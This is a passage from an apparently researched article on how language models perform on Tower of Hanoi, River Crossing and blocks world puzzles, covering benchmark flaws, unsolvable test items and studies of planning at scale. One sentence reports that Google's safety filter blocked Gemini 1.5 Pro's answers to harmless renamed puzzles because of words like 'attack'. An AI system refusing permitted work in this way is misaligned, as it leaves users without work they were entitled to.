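Sinha and colleagues suspected two causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's previous answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

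Qwen3 models with reasoning traces did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning can't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results either, because the models in the Apple study went wrong in lists that had been correct until then. Failed attempts in the trace could still have had some influence.

In a final experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. The table shows the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80 per cent of the time.

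| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly without a reasoning trace, couldn't manage even a handful. Sinha and colleagues point out that a sum can be split into parts and added in any order. In Tower of Hanoi, every move depends on the position left by the previous one, so completing 2,176 additions correctly doesn't show that a model can make as many correct moves.

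Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple study must have known the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. *LEAD* (2026) makes the division between planning and execution look less clear. It sorts the errors of OpenAI's o4-mini into choosing the wrong move and recording the resulting position wrongly. Most errors in Checker Jumping were in recording the position, while most in Tower of Hanoi were in choosing the move. One likely reason for the difference is that each disk in Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which makes positions easier to update.

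The standard method determines every move, so a solver that follows it doesn't need to plan when choosing one. A model that chooses a wrong move may have misapplied the method, which Sinha and colleagues would call an execution error, or stopped using it. Counting the errors doesn't show which happened.

### A million moves, one at a time

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin described MAKER, a system that solves the Tower of Hanoi without having a model write the whole solution as one long answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they report that MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that writes no separate reasoning trace before its answer.

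MAKER makes a new set of calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but not the rest of the solution so far. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes these on to the next set of calls.

The program also makes the model vote. It asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins by k votes is then

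1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, and the chance of completing all twenty disks is about 99.9 per cent. Without voting, the same model's chance would be about 1 in 10^456.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake on the same move. In a trial on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that two independent runs both got wrong. A few moves in the full solution were harder to settle, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. The program also threw away badly formatted replies and any longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

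In MAKER, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. A twenty-disk position is not much harder for a model than an eight-disk one if the position is in the prompt. This suggests that the models in the Apple study had trouble because they had to keep track of the position themselves over a long answer. The comparison isn't direct, however, because MAKER used different models and gave them the strategy.

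MAKER tests whether a model can apply a given rule once to a given position, with repeated attempts to catch errors. It doesn't test whether the model can find the rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, distinguishing the execution they studied from "insights" about how to solve a problem. They report using the strategy that models most often suggest when given none, which is some evidence that the models know it. But the perfect score belongs to the whole system, because people decided how to divide the task and the program handled memory and corrected GPT-4.1 mini's many mistakes.

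*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a less extreme version of the idea, in which the model gives only a few moves per request. The total number of tokens still dropped at eight disks or more. This is some evidence against the theory that models write less only to avoid listing a thousand moves, since no single request required such a list. But the total also depends on how many requests the model completed, so it is a poor measure of effort on its own.

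### What changes when a model can run code

Khan and colleagues believe that the Apple study measured an "agentic gap", the difference between what a model can work out and what it can do using only text. In their view, banning code turned a problem solver into a "human simulator" that had to write out each step.

Their own tests used River Crossing, not Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes wrongly declared the puzzle impossible. With access to Python, o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved puzzles with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that tried sequences of crossings from shortest to longest until one solved the puzzle.

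The two models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which has too many possible positions for a simple search. GPT-4o wrote a program around a faulty plan, ran it and gave an invalid solution without noticing. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but its program simulated the crossings and exposed the mistake. It then found a method that worked. (The puzzle is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, with nobody ever separated from their partner.)

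These tests gave the models a way to search, remember positions and check their work. They therefore measured whether a model could turn the rules into a program and respond sensibly to the result. The evidence is thin, only a few ChatGPT conversations, but it bears on part of Apple's reply about tools, where Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably take logical steps by itself could be expected to write complex code. In this case, o4-mini wrote the code even though it had failed at the steps.

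Shojaee and colleagues also argue that a model can use a tool without understanding the problem, so success with tools reveals little about reasoning. GPT-4o's confident wrong answer shows that this concern is reasonable. Shojaee and colleagues accept that testing models with tools is more useful when the program that solves the problem isn't already well known.

### Whether execution is part of reasoning

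Some of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Shojaee and colleagues count following logical steps consistently as part of reasoning, so they see a model's failure to carry out a method it has been given as a limit on its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues warn against treating such failures as an inability to reason, but they define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning the steps and executing them. A model that executes badly will therefore fail at reasoning tasks under their definition too.

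Failures of execution and failures of reasoning need different fixes. On Tower of Hanoi, a weak model succeeded once a program kept track of the position, divided up the work and took votes on the answers. Those measures would help much less on a three-pair River Crossing problem if the model didn't know which crossing to make next, because voting favors the model's most common answer even when it is wrong.

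## Whether the difficulty setting and the checker can be trusted

The case for puzzle tests assumes that raising N makes a puzzle harder in a controlled way and that a simulator marks every answer correctly. But adding a disk makes a puzzle harder in quite a different way from adding a block, and a simulator will mark every answer to an unsolvable puzzle wrong. The first version of the Apple study appears to have included unsolvable puzzles.

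### Tower of Hanoi: long solutions, easy moves

A Tower of Hanoi solution gets longer with every added disk, but choosing the next move never gets harder. The smallest disk moves on every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between there is only one legal move that doesn't involve it.

With three disks, the rule first moves disk 1, the smallest, to the third peg. Disk 2 can't go on top of disk 1, so it goes to the second peg. Disk 1 takes the next step in its cycle and lands on disk 2. Disk 3 is then the only other disk that can move, and it goes to the empty third peg. Disk 1 goes to the first peg, disk 2 goes onto disk 3, and disk 1 goes onto disk 2 to complete the tower.

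The even-numbered moves are forced. Nothing can go on top of the smallest disk, so the move must be between the other two pegs, and only the smaller of their top disks can move. Whether the puzzle has three disks or twenty, a player needs to look at the three top disks and remember if the smallest one has just moved.

Even someone who doesn't know the rule has few real decisions to make. Moving the same disk twice in a row is a waste, so the only choice is which way to move the smallest disk. An eight-disk solution involves this choice 128 times, and the right move is always to keep going round the pegs in the same direction.

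Lawsen criticized the Apple study for ranking puzzles by the number of moves they need, which mixes up how long a solution is with how hard it is to find. He considers blocks world harder than Tower of Hanoi, even though its solutions are much shorter. Whether he is right depends on which version of blocks world the solver gets and whether any valid plan is accepted.

### Blocks world: valid plans and shortest plans

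Unstacking every block and then rebuilding always gives a valid blocks world plan if the table is big enough. Gupta and Nau showed that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They traced the difficulty to deadlocks, in which no block in a group can move to its final position until another in the group has moved. Planning researchers had expected the cause to be actions that undo conditions needed elsewhere in the plan.

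Researchers had long used blocks world to study goals that interfere with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly. But a very simple procedure solves that problem in the fewest possible moves. It moves a block whenever that block can go straight to its final place. Block C belongs on the table, so it goes there first, then B goes onto C, and A onto B.

The procedure gets stuck only when blocks are in each other's way, which Gupta and Nau call a deadlock. Suppose that A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have B on C and A on D. Neither A nor B can go straight to its place, so one of them has to wait on the table. In general, the shortest plan has

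m − q + r

moves, where m is the number of blocks, q is the number already in their final places, and r is the smallest number of extra moves to the table that will break all the deadlocks. The Sussman anomaly takes 3 − 0 + 0 = 3 moves, and the deadlocked example takes 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Counting m and q is easy, so all the difficulty lies in r.

When deadlocks overlap, choosing the move that breaks the most deadlocks can lead to a longer plan. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving block J to the table breaks three deadlocks at once, more than any other move. But three other blocks have to go to the table anyway, and moving them also frees J. Every plan that puts J on the table takes at least 16 moves, while other plans take 15. Gupta and Nau proved that a fast way of making such choices would also solve the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain,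 which was already known to be hard.

In *Blocks World Revisited*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe finding the shortest plan as finding the smallest set of blocks that includes at least one from every deadlock. With 100 blocks, the hardest problems in practice have around 14 towers. The shortest plan is easier to find with fewer, taller towers or more, shorter ones, so two problems with the same number of blocks can differ greatly in difficulty.

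The way a researcher generates problems therefore matters too. One natural method is to place the blocks one at a time, choosing with equal probability between the table and the top of each existing tower. With three blocks, this leaves all of them on the table one time in six, although that is only one of 13 possible arrangements. Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World* page offers a program that gives every arrangement the same chance, and an optimal planner that can handle about 150 blocks. An ordinary program can therefore solve problems with 30 blocks, even though finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

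Small changes to the rules can matter more than extra blocks. Gupta and Nau found that their results still hold when blocks differ in size and a larger block can't be placed on a smaller one. If the blocks are the same size but the table has room for only a few stacks, valid plans are still easy to find. But with both restrictions, blocks world includes Tower of Hanoi, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

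The Apple study's version had only three stacks, and a fixed method solves all its problems:

1. Move all but the bottom block of the first stack onto the second stack.
2. Move the bottom block to the empty space, then move the others back on top of it, which restores their original order.
3. Build the goal by taking blocks from the two stacks in turn, starting with the second.

For an even number of blocks, this takes 2N − 1 moves, or 59 for 30 blocks. It requires no search, so the proof that blocks world is NP-hard has little bearing on the problems these models received. Lawsen also describes the number of possible moves as growing with the square of the number of blocks, which is true on an open table, but with three stacks a player never has more than six moves to choose from.

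### Comparing collapse points

The Apple study's collapse points can't be compared across puzzles. Collapsing at three pairs in River Crossing and at thirty blocks in blocks world doesn't mean the models were ten times better at blocks world.

The number of moves a puzzle requires isn't a reliable measure of its difficulty either. Shojaee and colleagues found that models got more than half their attempts right on Tower of Hanoi problems of around 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping problems of around ten. A short solution can still be hard to find. In River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, for example, there are 21 ways to fill the boat for the first crossing. Nine are safe, and there is no simple rule for choosing among them, whereas Tower of Hanoi has only two possible opening moves.

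Shojaee and colleagues reply that they use size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle. This is a good defence of their graphs, since a model that solves the puzzle with five disks but fails with ten has clearly reached some limit. But their conclusion departs from this by comparing different puzzles. It presents the contrast between about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and only four in River Crossing as one of the study's surprising results.

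Planning researchers had the same trouble long before language models. Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, observed that simple, fast algorithms written for the purpose could solve almost all of the field's standard test problems. Researchers had made the problems "difficult" by adding more packages and aeroplanes. Rintanen argued that such a narrow set was a poor measure of how good a planner was in general.

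Even within one puzzle, size is a reliable guide to difficulty only if everything else stays the same. In the Apple study's River Crossing problems, the boat also got bigger when the number of pairs rose from three to four.

### Six pairs in a boat for three

The first version of the Apple study reported results for river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and gave the boat's capacity as three. Lawsen pointed out in June 2025 that these puzzles have no solution.

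The reason is the rule that no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat can't take all six agents at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. Every actor must then be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The crossing that first produces this arrangement can leave at most three pairs on the far bank, for example when three agents join three actors already there.

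Somebody now has to row back. If all the agents on the far bank return, they undo the crossing, so one complete pair has to return instead, which leaves at least four pairs on the near bank. From then on, the boat can take one pair over, but a pair has to bring it back each time. The only way to make progress is for all the agents still on the near bank to cross together, but there are at least four of them and the boat has three seats. With five pairs, only three agents would be left, and they would fit.

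By the same argument, a two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across. A four-seat boat can get any number across, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back.

Lawsen called this the most serious fault in the study because the simulator had given models zero for unsolvable puzzles. He added that models had lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. He gives no transcript of a model doing this, though one would be strong evidence against automatic marking. A reply that only called the puzzle impossible would contain no list of moves, so the simulator would have had nothing to check.

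An appendix to the first version linked the three-seat boat to "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)", so someone on the team may have known about the limit. Puzzles above that size may even have used a bigger boat than the main text stated. In the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues accept that six or more pairs need a four-seat boat, and they report results only for smaller sizes.

The correction doesn't move the collapse point, because the models had already failed at three pairs. It does invalidate the study's evidence from the larger sizes, including any conclusion about effort, since a model that writes a short trace for an impossible puzzle hasn't necessarily stopped too soon.

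### The replication on solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts for puzzles with 2 to 100 pairs, and ran each combination of pair count and boat size ten times.

| Seats in the boat | Most pairs that can cross | How Gemini 2.5 Pro did |
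|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Little difficulty |
| 3 | 5 | Worst at four and five pairs, where it also used the most tokens |
| 4 | No limit | Reliable even with 100 pairs |

So five pairs were harder than a hundred. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain this by how many routes lead to a solution. With five pairs and three seats, very few do, and one wrong crossing can spoil the attempt. With four seats, the solver can repeat the same two crossings, so a hundred pairs take 197 crossings but almost no search. In that respect the largest puzzle resembles Tower of Hanoi, and Gemini's success on it is better evidence of careful execution than of planning. (At one point the paper describes puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats as the easier ones. By its own criterion these are impossible, and it presumably means four seats.)

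The replication makes a strong case against using the number of pairs to measure difficulty, but it is less convincing on why Apple's models failed. Its abstract says the original failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations", but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs, which is solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, perhaps because it was a stronger model or because it recognised a famous old puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't test the Apple study's models, but estimated their scores from the published graphs for comparison.

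### What the prompts asked for and which answers counted

The first version of the Apple study asked models for the "minimum sequence of moves" in blocks world and Checker Jumping, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen argues that a model following the instructions would have looked for the shortest blocks world plan, which is much harder than finding a valid one. A model might then use up its tokens improving a plan that the simulator would already have accepted.

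That could have happened, but Lawsen gives no trace in which it did. The fixed pattern of the problems also makes a short plan easier to find than his argument suggests. In Checker Jumping, asking for the "minimum" changes nothing, because all solutions are the same length. Checkers can't move backwards, so each red one has to jump over or be jumped by each blue one exactly once. That takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance always takes 2N slides. The revised prompts ask only for a sequence of moves, although the main text still says the aim in blocks world is to find the fewest moves.

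The prompts also include the answers to some of the easiest puzzles. The River Crossing prompt illustrates the answer format with a complete solution for two pairs, and the Checker Jumping prompt does the same for one checker of each colour. As with the three-disk example for Tower of Hanoi, a model could solve the puzzles at these sizes by copying the prompt.

Shojaee and colleagues left out replies in the wrong format, which is a less visible problem. This makes sense for studying where a list goes wrong, but it changes what an accuracy score means. Suppose a model replies 40 times, gives a list in the right format in 25 of the replies, and gets ten of the lists right. Its score is 40 per cent if only the lists count and 25 per cent if every attempt counts. PlanBench counts every attempt.

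The number of replies behind each score seems to have varied. With 25 samples, every score should be a multiple of 4 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1's published scores include 18.2 per cent at eight disks and 44.1 per cent at four blocks. Those scores require at least 11 and 34 replies respectively. Filtering may not be the reason, but readers can't assume that every score is based on 25 replies.

The filter matters most in the argument over long answers. A model that outputs a program, an explanation of the method or a refusal to list a thousand moves has done something different from one that makes an illegal move. Discarding the programs, explanations and refusals removes some of the best evidence for distinguishing the two cases.

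### Checks for a sound puzzle test

Most of these faults are cheap to prevent. A researcher can do the following before and after running the models:

- **Solve every problem first.** *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a River Crossing solver that explores all positions one crossing away, then two, and so on, until it either finds the shortest solution or runs out of positions. Six pairs and a boat have at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements, so a computer can check them almost instantly.
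- **Include impossible problems only on purpose.** They can be a good test if the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the checker accepts it. They should be mixed with solvable ones, or a model could score well by calling everything impossible.
- **Measure difficulty in more than one way.** Besides N, a researcher can report the length of the shortest solution and the number of positions that a simple search has to visit. Changing only one thing at a time, such as the number of towers for a fixed number of blocks, shows which feature causes the trouble.
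- **Vary the starting position.** The same 2026 dataset includes River Crossing problems in which some pairs have already crossed, so a model can't succeed by repeating one memorised sequence.
- **Match the prompt to the checker.** If the prompt asks for the shortest plan, the checker should compare the answer's length with the true minimum. If any valid plan will do, the prompt should say so.
- **Account for every reply.** The results should give separate counts for valid solutions, illegal moves, lists that stop early, refusals and unreadable answers, with the total number of attempts.
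- **Ask for the answer in more than one form.** Lawsen recommends this as a way to separate knowing the method from carrying it out. A model that writes a correct program but an incorrect list has a different problem from one that gets both wrong.
- **Test the checker too.** It should accept a valid plan that is longer than necessary, and reject one that follows every rule but stops a move short of the goal.

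## Whether models have mastered blocks world and Tower of Hanoi

In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's blocks world problems, which have three to five blocks. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve some problems with more than 500. This large improvement could mean that models have saturated a problem set or that they have mastered the puzzle. A problem set is saturated when the leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, which happens first with sets of small problems. Mastery is harder because it requires solving problems with any number of blocks, whatever their names, with very few mistakes, and noticing when a problem has no solution.

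### PlanBench scores up to September 2024

PlanBench's developers built it in 2022, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and kept testing new models on the same 600 blocks world problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* says progress was "surprisingly slow" until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. The table shows how many problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt. The renamed problems use PlanBench's misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block.

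| Model | Ordinary (of 600) | Renamed (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 beat o1-mini on the ordinary problems but solved only five of the renamed ones, while o1-mini solved 115. A model can evidently do well on ordinary blocks world in ways that don't carry over to the renamed version.

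GPT-4 did worse on the renamed problems than on the ordinary ones even when it was told what the strange words meant. The researchers gave it a key explaining, for example, that "object a craves object b" means block A is on block B. With the key, it solved 10 per cent of the renamed problems, compared with 35 per cent of the ordinary ones. This suggests that deciphering the words was not the only obstacle.

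Google's safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies to the renamed problems as possibly dangerous, presumably because of misleading names like "attack" and "pain", so the model has no score on them.

o1-preview's 587 correct answers come to 97.8 per cent, which left almost no room for later models to improve on the ordinary set. The same model did much worse when the researchers made the problems larger. They wrote 110 new ones with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 actions, and kept the ordinary names. o1-preview solved 23.6 per cent of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions.

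One of its printed answers fails but is close to a valid plan. Six blocks stand in a single tower, A-C-E-F-B-D from the bottom up, and the goal is E-F-A-C-B-D. The plan takes D off B, puts it on the table, takes B off F, and then stacks B on C. E is still on C, so this fourth action is illegal and the whole answer fails. Later the plan picks B up from the table, as if the fourth action had put it there. If the fourth action had put B on the table, and the plan had skipped the next two actions, which put D back on B, the result would have been a valid plan of 20 actions, the fewest possible.

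The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, such as C on D as well as D on C. o1-preview identified 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. It sometimes included justifications for these plans, in one case stating that A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random names, it identified only 16 impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5 per cent of the solvable ones impossible.

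Performance was similar on a second type of planning problem with more possible actions at each step. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that o1-preview solved 94 per cent of 200 such problems and 52 per cent of a renamed version.

The researchers had described earlier models as "approximate retrievers", which find something close to a remembered answer, and they thought OpenAI had trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner". They wrote that o1 solved nearly all the problems in the original small set, but that its gains were neither general nor robust. It cost $42.12 for 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. They also noted that o1-preview seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores on harder problems.

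### Problems with up to 477 blocks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set out to test newer models on problems that o1-preview would have been unlikely to solve. In the May 2026 revision of their study, they took eight domains (types of planning problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems for each, 360 in all. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models could not use tools.

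The blocks world problems have between 5 and 477 blocks. The longest plan found by LAMA, a standard classical planner, has 1,194 actions. The original PlanBench problems need at most 16 actions.

| Solver | Blocks world (of 45) | Blocks world, random names | All eight domains (of 360) | All eight, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 26 | 26 | 227 | 227 |
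| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

The first three rows are classical planners, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Renaming doesn't affect them, so their scores are the same in both versions.

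OpenAI's models went from solving no problems with GPT-3.5 to matching the planner LAMA with GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, but this lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved 21 more problems in Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and 15 more in Spanner, which is about collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Both domains involve repeating the same few actions many times. It solved 15 fewer problems about planetary rovers, nine fewer about lifts and seven fewer in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Together, the three planners solved at least 253 problems, more than any model.

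In blocks world, both of the newest Gemini models beat every planner. But the planners are a weak standard because they have to work on any PDDL problem and use no methods specific to blocks. A short program that uses the table-first method (unstack everything, then rebuild) would solve all 45 problems, and Katz and colleagues recommend this kind of standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 11 of the problems, even though they have an easy solution. It often used the same method as the program, so its failures probably had more to do with carrying out the plan than with finding one.

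These results show that the models had improved a lot since o1-preview but had not saturated the problem set. The best blocks world score on the ordinary problems was 78 per cent, and the models' scores still differed clearly.

### Recognition and reasoning

The last column of the table helps to show whether the models worked out plans from the rules or recognized familiar problems from the wording and reused their solutions. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 problems to 231. GPT-5's total fell by about a quarter, DeepSeek-R1's fell by about two fifths, and GPT-4.1's fell to zero.

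In blocks world alone, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random names, solving 39 problems compared with 35 with the original names. It attempted each problem only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance, but its success clearly didn't depend on the original names.

A model can still recognise a puzzle from the pattern of its rules. In its traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified blocks world, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting a floor) and Transport (vehicles delivering packages). It never identified Childsnack, Spanner, Rovers or Miconic, the lift problem.

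On renamed blocks world, then, the model could have remembered the table-first method and applied it to the random strings. It would still have had to match each string to its role and keep track of the blocks, which is a fair test of careful execution. But it wouldn't have had to find a method, so a high score is little evidence of how it would handle a puzzle it had never seen.

The four domains the model didn't identify are stronger evidence because it had no obvious remembered solution to fall back on. If its success with random names had come from memory, its scores should have fallen much further in these domains than in the four it recognised. The total scores for the two groups, each with 180 problems, show no such difference.

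| Model | Recognised by Gemini: ordinary → random names | Not recognised by Gemini: ordinary → random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't, so recognition seems to have made little difference to its score. This is good evidence that it can plan using rules that look unfamiliar.

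A trace that never mentions a domain's name doesn't rule out that the model used similar problems from its training, especially if Kambhampati is right that traces are an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer. The test also shows only that Gemini didn't need the names, not that it plans well in every domain. With random names, it solved 15 of the 45 rover problems, while LAMA solved 34.

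GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their scores in the domains that Gemini recognised. Perhaps they had relied on the ordinary names to identify the puzzles and recall well-known methods. But they also scored lower in these domains even with the ordinary names, so any extra difficulty might have lowered their scores more there. OpenAI hides GPT-5's reasoning traces, so outsiders can't check whether it recognised any of the puzzles.

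Other results on renamed problems vary even more. *An End-to-end Planning Framework with Agentic LLMs and PDDL* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines language models with a classical planner, and also reports tests of models alone. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent of PlanBench's renamed blocks world problems, which are small, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent. A language model marked these answers instead of a validator. The scores it gave GPT-5.4 differed by six points between runs, which is far too little to explain the gap between the two models.

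### The cost of a plan

A classical planner solves many of these problems in seconds on one ordinary processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB on specialised chips to run, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy for the same result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer reasoning traces for problems with random names, and some traces reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The extra computation partly made up for the loss of the original names.

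A planner also gives guarantees that a language model can't. It produces only valid plans, and many planners will eventually find a plan if one exists. A language model may write an invalid plan without warning, so its user also needs a validator. But a model can start from a description in ordinary English, so nobody has to write the rules in PDDL first. Someone who already has a PDDL file has little reason to pay for a language model unless the planner fails, which it does more often than Gemini in several domains.

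### Shortest plans

Most of these tests accept any valid plan, but Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans for very large problems (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, 2026). They asked it to collect certain blocks from different towers and stack them in a given order.

Their smallest mixed problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and moving block 3 onto block 16 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. In general, if no two goal blocks share a tower, the shortest plan has

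2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. The model has to work out the towers first, because the prompt lists facts such as "b34 is on b3" in scrambled order.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, each in its own tower of five to eight blocks. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of these problems within its 60-second limit. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model follows the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision".

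That is hard to accept given their own totals. On this set of problems, which have up to 220 goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a valid plan for about 58 per cent and a shortest plan for 21 per cent. By these figures, most of its valid plans were longer than necessary.

The problems are also easy for their size. Gupta and Nau showed that the hard part of finding a shortest plan is breaking deadlocks, and these problems have no deadlocks because each tower contains only one goal block. The solver clears all the goal blocks and then stacks them, so a one-line formula gives the length of the shortest plan. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58 per cent, but it found shortest plans for only 10 per cent of the problems. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary.

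They also disguised the puzzle as a problem about networks. Blocks became points, "on top of" became an arrow between two points, the table became a root, and the hand became a temporary holding point. The rules worked as before. Gemini still solved large problems in this form, though in the set with one goal block per tower it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. This disguise is better than random strings in one way, because the new names make sense together and shouldn't confuse the model. Gemini's success is further evidence that it doesn't depend on words like "block" and "stack".

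In both versions, as problems grew, Gemini reached a range of sizes where it solved some problems but failed others of similar or smaller size, so there was no clear size at which it began to fail. A solver that had mastered the method would be more consistent.

Some failures on the largest problems may occur because the model reaches its token limit. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, and that its failed attempts often used token counts near the top of the observed range. At that rate, a plan of 1,194 actions, the length of LAMA's longest plan for Corrêa and colleagues' problems, would take about 56,000 reasoning tokens. That is close to the 65,536-token limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached. A higher limit might therefore raise the scores even if the model planned no better.

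### Tower of Hanoi since the Apple study

There is less evidence on Tower of Hanoi, and studies test different numbers of disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Apple test with up to eight disks and found a similar collapse, at about seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1.

La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5, which was released two months after the Apple study. They required the shortest solution and report a success rate of 73 per cent for the model alone and 90 per cent for their system with a planner. They present this as a correction to the Apple study, which had tested mainly Claude and DeepSeek models. The 73 per cent is hard to interpret because the 17-point gap matches neither of the other leads they report for their system, six points on average and 14 points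 at seven disks. They didn't use the high reasoning settings that some models offer, so GPT-5-mini may be capable of more. Still, a small model that often succeeds at around seven disks does better than most models could in early 2025, though this is well short of mastery.

Models that do better on puzzles overall can still do worse on Tower of Hanoi. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six passed the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed it, although it had the best overall results, with about 80 per cent of its answers correct, and reached a higher level than the others on checker jumping. The study records a pass or a fail for each model at each level, so a single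 mistake could have decided the Tower of Hanoi result.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study because it looks at how models fail as well as how often. Goedecke and Lawsen had suggested that models often decline to write out a long solution, but neither had counted how often this happens. The study gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks, 30 for each number of disks. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into those where the tested model gave up, stating that the solution was too long for it, and those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

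| Model | Failures from giving up | Failures from a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
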